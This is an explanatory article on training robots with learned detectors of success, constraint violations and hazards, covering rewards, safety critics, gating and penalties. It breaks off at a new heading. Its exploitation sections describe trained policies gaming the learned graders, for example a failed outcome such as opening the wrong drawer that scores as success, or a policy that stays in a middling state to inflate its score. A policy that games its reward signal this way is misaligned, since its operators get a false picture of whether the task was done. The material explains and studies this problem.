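# Training agents with learned detectors of success, constraint violations and hazards, and how policies exploit those detectors

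## What are these detectors, and why are agents trained with them?

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones. Engineers often get that signal from a second learned model, a detector, which takes in the robot's sensor data and outputs a judgement, such as that the task is done or that the arm is about to hit something. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real arm to slide a book into a free slot on a shelf using only colour camera images of 84 by 84 pixels, with no joint-angle readings and no sensor in the shelf. They trained a neural network to tell pictures of a shelved book from other pictures, starting from 80 examples of success, and used its output as the arm's training signal. During practice, a person answered 75 yes-or-no questions about whether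 a particular picture showed success. After about three hours of practice, the arm shelved the book in all ten test trials.

The method behind this is reinforcement learning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe it as learning from interaction, where the agent has only rewards and penalties to guide it and is never told which action is right. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The reward is a number given after each action to indicate how well things are going. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position to some stopping point. Training alternates between running episodes and adjusting the policy so that actions that led to more total reward become more probable. The total usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below one for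 every step of delay. Later rewards are included because the benefit of an action can come long after the agent takes it. For example, a good grip on the book may bring no reward until the book is in the slot.

In a simulator, the reward is often easy to write because the program already holds the position of every object and can test whether the book is in place. A physical robot has no such record, so someone has to build a vision system for the task or attach extra sensors. Singh and colleagues note that earlier projects used thermal cameras to follow liquids, accelerometers on doors, and motion-capture rigs. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, add that rope and cloth are harder still, because every part of the object would need its own sensor. Simpler rewards can be earned without completing the task. In a task that called for draping a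 cloth over a box, Singh and colleagues rewarded an arm only for bringing its gripper close to a target position. The gripper went straight to the target, and the cloth did not end up draped over the box.

People, on the other hand, can usually see at a glance whether a book is on a shelf, but training can take too many attempts for people to judge them all. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) notes that an earlier grasping system, QT-Opt, needed over 500,000 trials to learn its one skill. At five seconds per trial, grading them would take a person roughly 700 hours. The MT-Opt system covered twelve tasks on seven robots. For each task, people labelled about 5,000 images, and a detector trained on those labels graded the last image of every episode as 0 or 1. The main reason to use a detector is that it extends a limited amount of human judgement to a very large number of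 attempts.

### Three kinds of detector

Besides success, a robot's designers want to know about goal-blocking conditions, which are states or events that keep the task from counting as achieved: failures, broken constraints, hazards, and states with no way back. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that tips over a carton of milk while taking it out of a fridge. Somebody must wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can practise again. Some conditions are much harder to see. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot told to wash a cup, and points out that completing the washing motions does not establish that the cup is clean.

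Programmers can sometimes write explicit checks for these conditions. *RDGen* (2026), a method for generating robot demonstrations in simulation, stops an attempt if the robot makes unsafe contact with the table, pushes the target object out of place, or repeatedly fails to find joint angles for the requested movement. These appear to be programmed checks. Learned detectors are used when nobody can write such a check, and they fall into three kinds.

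A success classifier outputs the probability that the task has been accomplished. The bookshelf network is one.

A constraint predictor estimates whether the agent will break a stated rule later on. Its usual form is the safety critic, which takes a state and a proposed action and estimates a discounted probability of violation. Write c = 1 for a step on which the agent breaks the rule and c = 0 for any other step, and let γ be the discount factor. The critic then estimates the expected value of

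c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

for an agent that takes the proposed action and follows its policy from then on. Thananjeyan and colleagues assume that an episode ends at the first violation, so at most one term in the sum is nonzero. With γ = 1 the estimate is simply the probability that the agent ever breaks the rule. With γ = 0.9, a certain violation ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35, so nearer dangers weigh more.

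A hazard detector classifies the agent's current state or next action as safe or dangerous. *Trial without Error* (2017) trains one, called a Blocker, to imitate a person who watches an agent play video games and labels some of its actions as catastrophic. Hazard detectors overlap with constraint predictors, since a warning that the agent is about to fall is also a prediction. In practice, they differ mostly in where their training signal comes from and how far ahead they have to predict.

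Older detectors each served one task, but newer ones build on large pretrained models and take the task as an input, for instance as a written instruction, so a single model can grade many tasks. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 114 such methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They group success judgements and failure forecasts together as outcome models, which judge whether a specified event has occurred or will occur. In their view, a reusable grader is appealing because it saves the work of designing a new reward for every task a robot takes on.

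### What a detector's output does during training

The most direct use of a detector is as a reward. The agent is trained to increase the success classifier's output, as the arm with the book was.

A detector for something bad can supply a penalty instead. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) deals with irreversible states, such as when an object has rolled out of the robot's reach. After entering one, the agent always receives a constant reward slightly below the task's normal minimum, so every action leading there is worse than every action that avoids it. *MESA* (2021) mentions that a safety critic's predicted risk can be used either as a penalty in the training objective or to filter out dangerous actions.

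The second option uses the detector as a gate. In Recovery RL, one policy proposes actions to pursue the task. If the safety critic's estimate for an action exceeds a set threshold, a second policy, trained to reduce the risk, acts instead. The Blocker in *Trial without Error* uses simpler replacements. In Pong it swaps a blocked action for "up", and in Space Invaders it keeps the agent's action but removes the firing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a gate that changes an unsafe action as little as it can to make it safe by the critic's estimate. Even when a gate leaves the reward function unchanged, it affects what the policy learns, because the policy experiences only the consequences of allowed actions and replacements.

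The remaining role is to end the episode. *RDGen* cuts attempts short at invalid or unrecoverable states because experience gathered there is unlikely to lead to success. *Leave no Trace* (2017) ends attempts based on a learned estimate. It trains one policy for the task and another that returns the robot to its starting position, and it learns to estimate how well that return will go from any given point. If the estimate for a proposed action is too low, the robot does not take the action, the attempt stops, and the return policy takes over.

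Combinations like this are common, and they make errors more harmful. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a success classifier that provides the reward and also ends the attempt once its output exceeds 0.95 on two consecutive frames. They warn that a false positive can both stop an unfinished attempt and corrupt the values from which the agent later learns. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) test a recipe that uses two outputs of one model, Robometer. The reward is Robometer's estimate of progress minus a small penalty per step, and the episode ends when its estimate of success exceeds 0.6.

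### Errors, and which ones matter

A detector gives a false positive when it reports a condition that does not hold, and a false negative when it misses one that does. How often it makes each error depends on its input, so an error rate measured on one set of images may not hold for another. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a detector learned from and the behaviour it later has to judge. Zhang and colleagues tracked a fixed classifier through two changes of scene while a robot arm learned to push a piece of candy. Its agreement with a person's confirmations of success fell to about 46 per cent, where chance would give 50. A classifier that they kept updating ended near 96 per cent. This was a single run, and the measure counts real successes as failures if nobody confirmed them, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

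The images a detector receives change with the lighting and background, but also as training changes what the robot does. Kalashnikov and colleagues had to keep labelling new images and retraining their detector, partly because the room changed and partly because of what they call "novel states which the robot discovers", which examples collected beforehand may not include. According to Liang and colleagues, a success judgement can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover.

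The two directions of error do not do equal damage, and which one is worse depends on what the detector is for.

| Detector | Error in the policy's favour | Error against the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success classifier | False positive: a failed attempt earns a high score (false credit) | False negative: a real success earns nothing |
| Constraint predictor or hazard detector | False negative: a dangerous state or action passes as safe (missed hazard) | False positive: a safe action draws a penalty or a block (false alarm) |

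Lin and colleagues directly tested how errors in a success classifier affect training. They trained an arm to reach a point in space and corrupted its rewards at random, making a share of the negative rewards positive in some runs and a share of the positive rewards negative in others. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose. They explain that missing rewards slow learning, but the agent can still learn to reach the goal as long as some other successes are rewarded. Rewarding a failure, however, encourages the agent to repeat it.

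The comparison is a little unfair because failures far outnumber successes early in training, so flipping a tenth of the failures creates many more errors than flipping a tenth of the successes. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) held the total amount of error equal in a different setting, language models that reward their own answers. Errors that over-reward still did much more harm than errors that under-reward. At the same overall rate, errors that depended on the policy's own behaviour were also worse than errors that did not. This matters because a learned detector's errors are seldom random. It tends to misjudge the same sort of scene each time, so the policy can exploit the same error repeatedly. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also finds false positives more harmful, in a formal analysis of rewards from models trained on images and text. False positives raise the bound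 on how far the reward can bias learning, which false negatives do not change.

For a hazard detector, "positive" means danger rather than success, so the more serious error is the false negative. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) therefore singles out recall, the share of bad actions that a blocker catches, and sets 100 per cent as the target. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses. False alarms can hinder learning, because an agent that is blocked from doing anything learns nothing. But they push the policy away from the situations the detector misjudges, whereas false credit for success and missed hazards draw the policy towards them.

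### Exploitation

Exploitation occurs when training shifts a policy towards behaviour that the detector misjudges in the policy's favour. A success classifier may count a failure as a success, or a hazard detector may miss a hazard. Researchers often describe this as trickery, though it doesn't require any intent to deceive. For example, *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, refers to "adversarial" states that fool the classifier.

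Suppose the bookshelf classifier gives a high score to a book that leans against the front edge of the shelf. Early in training, the arm sometimes leaves the book there by accident. Each accident scores about as high as a real success, so the next adjustment makes the movements that preceded it more probable, and the next batch of attempts contains more leaning books. Because the adjustment uses only the score, and not what the score was supposed to measure, this can happen without the policy having a model of the classifier or aiming to deceive anyone. Luo and colleagues state that training shifts a policy towards outcomes that score higher than the attempts they compete with. In their experiments, one such outcome was opening the wrong drawer.

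Exploitation develops during training, so a detector's error rate on a fixed set of videos cannot show it. Showing it requires knowing the ground-truth outcome, measured independently of the detector, both before and after training. A low success rate alone is weak evidence of exploitation. Singh and colleagues also trained policies against a classifier that they fixed in advance, and those policies failed every trial on three real tasks. The researchers say such classifiers can be exploited, and that may well be what happened, but the policies could also have failed because the reward gave them too little to learn from.

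## How is a success classifier trained and turned into a reward?

Training starts with labelled images. An operator steers the robot through the task a few times and marks each camera frame 1 if it shows the finished task and 0 if it doesn't. A neural network then learns to turn a frame into a number p between 0 and 1. It usually learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a frame with label y is

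−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

With natural logarithms, the loss for a frame of real success is about 0.11 if the network outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

The mix of successes and failures in the training set affects how closely p matches the true probability of success, p(success | state). Given the same ambiguous image, a network trained on equal numbers of successes and failures will output a higher p than one trained on five failures for every success.

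There are two common ways to turn p into a reward. *SERL* uses the logarithm, r(s) = log p(success | s). The alternative is to pick a threshold and pay 1 above it and 0 below it. Suppose a robot has to push a plug into a socket, and a classifier gives the following outputs (the numbers are invented):

| State | p | log p | 1 if p > 0.85, else 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in the air | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0 |
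| Plug resting against the socket | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Plug halfway in | 0.87 | −0.14 | 1 |
| Plug fully in | 0.98 | −0.02 | 1 |

The logarithmic reward gives the robot 96 per cent of the possible improvement for resting the plug against the socket. This helps early in training, because the reward rises before the robot has ever succeeded, but it leaves little to gain from finishing. The threshold gives no reward for the resting plug and the full reward for the half-inserted one, though the classifier's outputs for the two differ by only 0.07. So a small error in p barely changes the logarithmic reward, but near the threshold it can earn a failure the full reward.

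### Rewards as probabilities of an event

Probability theory gives a reason to use the logarithm. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes a task by an event that may or may not happen at each step, such as the plug being in the socket, and defines the reward as the log-probability of that event. Any bounded reward can be written in this form after subtracting its maximum. The robot doesn't have to observe the event, because the reward requires only a probability, which is all a camera and a classifier can provide.

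The designer still has to decide when the event should happen. Fu and colleagues offer three options, which they call queries. Let eₜ = 1 mean that the event happens at step t, let pₜ be its probability at that step, and let τ be the sequence of states and actions up to the last step, T. For each query, we assume that the event happened as requested and work out which sequences would then be likely.

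- ALL requests the event at every step. The target is p(τ | e₁ = 1, …, e_T = 1), and an attempt scores log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T.
- AT requests it at one chosen step, k. The target is p(τ | eₖ = 1), and an attempt scores log pₖ.
- ANY requests it at least once. The target is p(τ | e₁ = 1 or … or e_T = 1), and an attempt scores log[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T)].

In all three cases, the policy maximises the expected score plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The scores can also build up backwards from the end of the attempt, which is how a learning algorithm uses them. If Qₜ is the score from step t onwards, ALL gives Qₜ = log pₜ + Qₜ₊₁, and ANY gives

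Qₜ = log[pₜ + (1 − pₜ) exp(Qₜ₊₁)]

In words, either the event happens now, or it doesn't happen now and happens later.

Take the plug again, with three steps and two possible behaviours. In the first, the robot holds the plug against the socket throughout, and the classifier outputs 0.4 each time. In the second, it draws back to line the plug up and then pushes it in, for outputs of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95. Before taking logarithms, the scores are:

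| Behaviour | ALL | AT the last step | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the plug against the socket | 0.064 | 0.40 | 0.784 |
| Draws back, then inserts it | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.955 |

Under ALL, holding the plug scores about 27 times as high as inserting it, because every step spent lining up lowers the score. Under AT or ANY, inserting it scores higher. ALL suits tasks that require something at every step, like balancing or not hitting anything. For a task that only has to succeed once, ANY is closer to what people mean. Adding up *SERL*'s log p over an episode gives the ALL score, apart from discounting, even for a task that only has to succeed once, such as routing a cable into a clip.

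ANY also has a weakness. If the attempt lasts ten steps, with the held plug still at 0.4 on every step and the inserted plug at 0.95 on one step and 0.05 on the other nine, holding scores 0.994 and inserting scores 0.968. The formula treats each step as a new chance for the event to happen, but ten pictures of the same resting plug carry hardly more evidence of success than one. A policy can therefore push its estimated probability of success close to 1 by staying in a state with a middling score.

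Fu and colleagues compared ALL and ANY on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target. They wrote the event probabilities by hand, so classifier errors could not affect the results. The average distance to the target was about the same (0.59 for ALL and 0.61 for ANY), but the closest approach was 0.36 under ALL and 0.25 under ANY. The direction of this difference fits the theory, but its size is uncertain because there were five trials per query and each closest-approach figure had a spread of about 0.2.

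### Learning future success directly

Most methods train one network to classify whether the present state is a success and another to learn which actions now will lead to success later. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) uses a single network for both, in a method called recursive classification of examples. The user provides examples of states where the task is complete, 200 per task in the main experiments, and the robot's own experience provides the rest of the training data.

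Their network, C, takes a state and an action. Its odds, C/(1 − C), estimate the discounted probability that the robot will solve the task in the future. For a perfectly trained network, these odds satisfy

odds now = (1 − γ) p(success | s) + γ × (expected odds at the next step)

where γ is the discount factor. During training, the target output is 1 for the success examples. For an ordinary step of experience, let w be the network's own odds at the following step. The target is then γw/(1 + γw). With γ = 0.9 and w = 0.5, for instance, the target is 0.31, which corresponds to odds of 0.45, or exactly 0.9 × 0.5. So the estimate of success passes back one step and loses a tenth of its value on the way. The policy learns to choose actions with a high C.

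Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, when the states are few enough to list in a table, this is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with (1 − γ) p(success | s) as the reward, although the method never computes that reward. On seven simulated manipulation tasks, including hammering a nail, it did better than methods that first learn a reward. It struggled with harder image-based tasks, and its predictions were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match the actual frequency of success. The method doesn't need a learned reward model, but the policy still maximises the output of a learned model of success, so it could still exploit that model's errors.

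The same work points out an ambiguity in learning from success examples. Suppose a person tidying a room usually puts things on a shelf at eye level, while the robot's own experience mostly involves the bottom shelf. A classifier that compares the two sets of data will rate the higher shelf as the better outcome, even if either would do. Estimating how likely a state is to count as success also requires knowing how often the person was in that state without succeeding, which a collection of successes doesn't show.

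### A recipe for real robots

For physical robot arms, researchers have tended to train a separate classifier for each task, which is simpler. *SERL* used classifiers for routing cables and for moving an object between bins. For inserting a component into a circuit board, it used a hand-written reward based on the gripper's position, on the assumption that the component stayed fixed in the gripper. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the follow-up system, HIL-SERL, which drops the logarithm and gives a reward of 1 when the classifier labels the task finished and 0 otherwise.

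To collect the labels, an operator steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions, and clicks a button when the task is complete. Operators typically collect about 200 success frames and 1,000 failure frames in around five minutes. The software crops each frame to the relevant area and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels. The classifier consists of ResNet-10, a small image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and two further layers that use its features to classify the frame as a success or failure. It trains for only 100 iterations.

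The classifier's camera views depend on the task. For pushing a memory module into a motherboard, the classifier receives images from two cameras on the robot's wrist. For picking up and inserting a USB connector, it receives only a side view, while the policy receives the side view and both wrist views. The classifier gives the same reward to two states that look identical in its images, even if the policy's images show a difference.

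The classifiers reached accuracies of 95 to 99 per cent, depending on the task, but these figures are less reassuring than they look. If the test frames had the same mix as the training frames, a classifier that labelled every frame a failure would be right 83 per cent of the time. If a classifier wrongly passed 3 per cent of failed frames at random, about 95 per cent of failed attempts lasting 100 frames would also contain at least one false positive. Real errors cluster in similar scenes, so the true share would be lower, but accuracy per frame still overstates accuracy per attempt. For some tasks, the operators therefore recorded more frames like those the classifier got wrong, including both failures it had passed and successes it had rejected.

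A 0/1 reward still encourages speed because later rewards are discounted. The memory task uses a discount factor of 0.97 and ten decisions per second. If the first reward ends the attempt, a success after five seconds is worth 0.22 at the start, compared with 0.47 for a success after two and a half seconds.

HIL-SERL's final policies succeeded every time on all the reported tasks, most of them after one to two and a half hours of training. That is impressive for a reward with so little information, but the policies also had human help. Each started from 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and in most tasks a person took over the controls whenever the robot got stuck or went somewhere bad. Both would tend to keep the policy close to real successes and away from odd states that a classifier might misjudge. For one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, Luo and colleagues (2024) had a person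 judge each attempt instead of a classifier.

*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) gives a more recent version of the recipe. The paper is mainly about letting operators correct a robot by pushing it with their hands, but it also documents the reward in detail. Johannsmeier and Narang trained a classifier for each of four insertion tasks, including memory modules and a busbar, which carries power across a tray of data-centre equipment. The network is again a ResNet-10 with two layers on top, and it receives images from the wrist cameras. The ResNet's weights stay fixed, and only the added layers are trained. Each task has about 1,500 frames of success and 3,000 of failure, which is more data than in HIL-SERL.

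Many of those failures are hard negatives, which are failed examples that closely resemble success. The operator deliberately recorded modules that were partly inserted, sat unevenly or touched the wrong slot. Johannsmeier and Narang report that such examples reduce false positives when the classifier supplies the reward. The reward is 1 if the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. Compared with a threshold of 0.5, this misses some real successes but rewards fewer failures, which is a sensible trade when rewarding a failure does more harm than missing a success.

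The PAKT classifier stays fixed once the policy starts to learn, so it depends on the operator anticipating the right near misses. Other systems add examples during training, either by treating states the policy visits as failures or by asking a person to label selected images.

### Detectors built on vision-language models

To grade many tasks with one detector, researchers turned to vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) turn success detection into a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" They call this format SuccessVQA, after visual question answering.

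People watched recordings of attempts and marked the moment of success, if there was one. Where they disagreed, the majority decided. Du and colleagues cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds and kept eight frames from each. They labeled a clip "yes" if it ended with the task done and "no" otherwise, then trained Flamingo, a three-billion-parameter model, to give these answers. They had about 547,000 attempts in a simulated household and about 102,000 demonstrations of six gear tasks on a real robot arm. They counted a whole gear episode as successful only if the first clip got a "no" and the last got a "yes", so that a gear already in place would not earn credit.

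Du and colleagues hoped that Flamingo's broad knowledge of language and images would help it cope with tasks and scenes outside its training data, and to a degree it did. On household tasks new to both models, Flamingo scored 59 per cent, whereas a specialised detector scored 50, the same as guessing. They cautioned that Flamingo's false positives and negatives need further study before it is used as a reward.

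More recent systems often give a graded score, which makes them reward models in the full sense. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models that watch a complete attempt and rate the final state from 1 to 5. A 1 means that nothing relevant to the goal has changed, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, a 4 means a near miss with one minor requirement unmet, and a 5 means that every requirement is met. A near miss therefore earns three-quarters of the difference between the worst score and the best.

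They chose the five-level scale after an experiment in simulation. They trained three versions of a vision-language model, one to predict success or failure, one to predict progress on a continuous scale, and one to predict progress in five levels. They then used each version as the reward on three manipulation tasks. Policies trained with either progress scale did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's true reward, while policies trained with the success-or-failure predictions did much worse. The two progress scales performed about equally, and five levels are easier for people to label consistently.

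Finding failures was harder, because most of the videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. Lee and colleagues created failures from these in two ways. First, they kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and partial progress if it is to put the pepper on a shelf. Second, they cut the video off before the task was finished. Another model checked each new example against the scoring rules and threw out the doubtful ones. Together with RoboArena, a set of real policy evaluations scored by people, this produced 45,072 training examples, which they used to train versions of the open model Qwen3-VL with four and eight billion parameters.

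Altering demonstrations is an easy way to get examples of failure, but these examples show a robot competently doing something else or competently doing half the task. Examples of a robot gripping badly, dropping the object next to the target or leaving the plug halfway in come mainly from the RoboArena recordings, which all use one type of robot.

*Robometer* (2026) takes its training signal partly from elsewhere, as its subtitle, *Scaling General-Purpose Robotic Reward Models via Trajectory Comparisons*, indicates. With comparisons, the model learns which of two attempts is better. A common way to turn such judgements into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each attempt a score R and sets

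probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + exp[R(B) − R(A)])

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the judgements. For example, a lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of winning. Comparisons are useful in robotics because they can include failed attempts without anyone deciding exactly how far each one got. The trained *Robometer* model outputs the estimates of progress and success that the CriticHack recipe relies on.

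It is also possible to skip the specialised training and simply ask a general model whether an attempt worked. In this role the model is a frozen verifier, since its weights never change. Flamingo was close to guessing when Du and colleagues tried it this way in 2023. Lee and colleagues ran a later test on a real arm with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model with robotics training, which they gave the same five-point scale and no further training. They started from an existing policy and improved it with rewards from three different graders. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials:

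| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The frozen general model helped with the drawer but hardly with the monkey, where the result differed from the starting policy's by one trial. The person's rewards worked best, even though they were only 0 or 1. So learned success signals probably did worse in the simulation experiment more because success is hard to predict than because of any fault in 0/1 rewards.

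### What the score means

Two reward models can both output 0.8 and mean quite different things by it. Four meanings are common:

| Output | What a high score indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The task is done | How close a failure came |
| Progress | Much of the task is done | Whether the rest will follow |
| Preference | This attempt is better than another | Whether either attempt succeeded |
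| Expected return | The policy is likely to succeed from here | Whether it has succeeded yet |

If the instruction is to open a drawer fully and the drawer is three-quarters open, an accurate success classifier gives it a low score and an accurate progress model gives it a fairly high one. A preference model ranks it above a closed drawer, but adding ten points to every attempt's score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so comparisons alone do not determine the threshold for success. The expected return is high if the current policy nearly always finishes from this position and low if the policy tends to let go.

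These differences affect what the agent learns. If a progress score is given at every step, a robot can keep collecting reward by sitting in front of a nearly open drawer without finishing the task. RoboReward avoids this by giving one score at the end of the attempt, and the CriticHack recipe subtracts a small penalty for each step. Expected return also changes as the policy improves, so an estimate made for a clumsy robot will be wrong for a skilled one. The network in recursive classification estimates a return, so it has to keep learning alongside the policy.

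## How do constraint predictors and hazard detectors shape training?

A sensor or a simple program can often tell that a robot has fallen or dropped something. By then it is too late to prevent the accident, and the signal does not identify the earlier actions that caused it. A safety critic turns the signal into a warning by passing it back to earlier states. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the recursion

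Q = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q next]

Here c is 1 for a violation, γ is the discount factor, Q is the critic's score, and E[Q next] is the average score at the next step when the agent follows its current policy. A violating state scores 1, and any other state scores γ times the score expected next. In training, the critic's network learns to match these values, using its own estimate of the next step's score. A violation therefore raises the scores of the states just before it, then of the states before those.

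Suppose γ is 0.9 and a sliding cup is three steps from a certain fall off a table, which ends the episode. The critic's scores depend on how the fall itself is labelled:

| Steps before the fall | Score if the fall has c = 1 | Score if the fall has c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.656 |

If a gate blocks actions that score above 0.7, then with the correct label it first blocks an action three steps before the fall. With a learned detector that scores the fall at 0.9, the state three steps before scores only 0.656, so the gate acts one step later, which may be too late to save the cup. If the detector scored the fall at 0.75, even the last step before it would score only 0.675, and the gate would never act in time. The critic has learned the recursion perfectly in all these cases, so the late or missed block comes entirely from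 the label.

The discount factor and the threshold determine how early a warning can come. With Thananjeyan and colleagues' settings, the gate can catch an inevitable violation two to eight steps ahead, depending on the task. A violation with a 50 per cent chance scores half as much, so the gate catches it later or not at all. Raising γ gives earlier warnings, but they found that raising it too far makes safe and unsafe states harder to tell apart.

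### Blocking, recovering and penalising

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL, which trains a safety critic where accidents are tolerable and then uses it to restrict the agent on a harder task. At each step, the software samples several actions from the policy and discards those whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, 0.1 by default. It chooses among the rest in proportion to their probability under the policy. If every sampled action exceeds the threshold, it takes the least risky one.

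The SQRL experiments used three simulated tasks. In one, an agent with noisy movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them. In another, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to speed up to 0.4. In the third, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had before. While learning the new tasks, the first agent fell into the lava about 1 per cent of the time and the walking robot fell over about 5 per cent of the time. Without the safety critic, the walking robot fell about three times as often. The hand dropped the cube less than with any other method, but turned it less well than a hand trained without restrictions, apparently because the critic made it too cautious. The threshold controlled this trade-off: at 0.05 the first agent went around the lava, and at 0.2 it took the bridge.

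The critic learned from accurate labels, because each task supplied an indicator of whether the agent had fallen or dropped the cube. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the risk stays below the threshold throughout training, but only under strong assumptions. One is that the critic is exactly right about the states and actions it was trained on. Another is that its earlier training covered everything the agent does on the new task, which is doubtful for a robot learning to move faster than it ever has.

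A critic can also be too pessimistic if it learns from old behaviour. Early in training, a careful action often precedes a clumsy one, so the critic rates the careful action as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic mainly on recent attempts made while it was already restricting the policy.

In Recovery RL, a recovery policy takes over when a critic predicts too much risk. The critic needs violations to learn from, so Thananjeyan and colleagues caused some on purpose before training began. They steered agents into the nearest obstacle, or added noise to an arm's controls as it approached a group of blocks. For the basic block task, they collected 20,000 steps of experience, 363 of which contained violations. Skipping this preparation made the results much worse.

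When the recovery policy takes over, the software records the outcome as if the task policy's own proposal had caused it. If the task policy proposes a hard push and the recovery policy backs the arm away instead, the record shows a hard push followed by a retreat, and the task policy learns that proposing hard pushes does not advance the task. Without this relabelling, the agents rarely completed their tasks. The relabelling also makes the critic's mistakes part of the environment in which the policy learns. If the critic wrongly judges a dangerous push safe, the push keeps whatever reward it earns.

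Recovery RL achieved between 2 and 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and three times as many on a surgical robot arm that had to steer around obstacles. The rival methods that used a safety critic had the same network design and the same prepared data, so the gap reflects how each method used the predictions. Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. The ranges below cover two versions of the recovery policy:

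| Task | Violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 95–98% |
| Maze, with the agent's position given | 83–86% |
| Maze, from images | 58–72% |
| Lifting a block near a moving obstacle | 27–55% |
| Real arm avoiding obstacles, from images | 0% |

A high figure means the critic usually flagged the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation, perhaps because the warning came too late. On the real arm, every violation happened while the critic rated the arm's actions as safe enough.

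The labels may have contributed to the problem. In simulation, a program detected collisions and counted a block as toppled if it tilted by at least 15 degrees. On the real arm, a neural network inferred collisions from the robot's readings and joint positions. Any collision this network missed would have taught the critic that the preceding actions were safe. But the critic also had to work from real camera images with only 6,000 steps of prepared data, so the results cannot show how much of the problem came from the labels.

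Instead of blocking an action, training can make it less rewarding. The simplest penalty subtracts a constant, λ, from the reward for each violation and needs no prediction. A critic that predicts the risk of a violation, Q, can spread the penalty over earlier steps by changing the reward from R to R − λQ. With λ = 50, for example, an action with a predicted risk of 0.2 loses 10 points of reward.

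Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training. They minimise

policy loss + λ(E[Q] − ε)

where ε is the permitted risk. The multiplier λ rises while the average predicted risk is above ε and falls while it is below. A critic that misses a hazard therefore does damage beyond the states it misjudges. It lowers the average predicted risk, which lowers λ, which weakens the penalty everywhere. Choosing a starting value is also awkward. The best ones that Thananjeyan and colleagues found ranged from 10 to 5,000, depending on the task.

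Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, multiply the reward by a critic's predicted probability of staying safe, so an action that is certain to break the rule earns nothing. The critic's labels come from the environment's cost function, which adds up costs and counts an attempt as unsafe once they exceed an allowance. A large enough reward can still outweigh the risk. Suppose a safe action earns 20 and an action with an even chance of a violation earns 200. Multiplying by 0.5 leaves the risky action worth 100. Mhamed and Gu therefore raise the probability to a power. With a power of 4, the risky action is worth 12.5, less than the safe one. High powers, however, magnify small errors in the critic. With a power of 50, a safe action that the critic rates at 0.98 loses almost two-thirds of its reward. The method also requires positive rewards. If the agent received −1 per step, multiplying by a low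 probability of safety would shrink the loss and favor dangerous actions.

Heavy penalties early in training can make an agent too cautious to learn the task. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, show this in a grid world where an agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water. After some early penalties, the agent moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start and never reliably reached the goal. An agent that also received its distance to the nearest water learned to cross. Since robots rarely have such a measurement, Mani and colleagues train a network to predict how many steps remain before a violation, and give the prediction to the policy as an extra input. They label steps by counting back from the end of a failed episode or from a step where the environment assigned a cost. The prediction doesn't block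 or penalise any action, but the policy still depends on the labels, which treat a harm as safe if it neither ends the episode nor incurs a cost.

### When the danger itself has to be inferred

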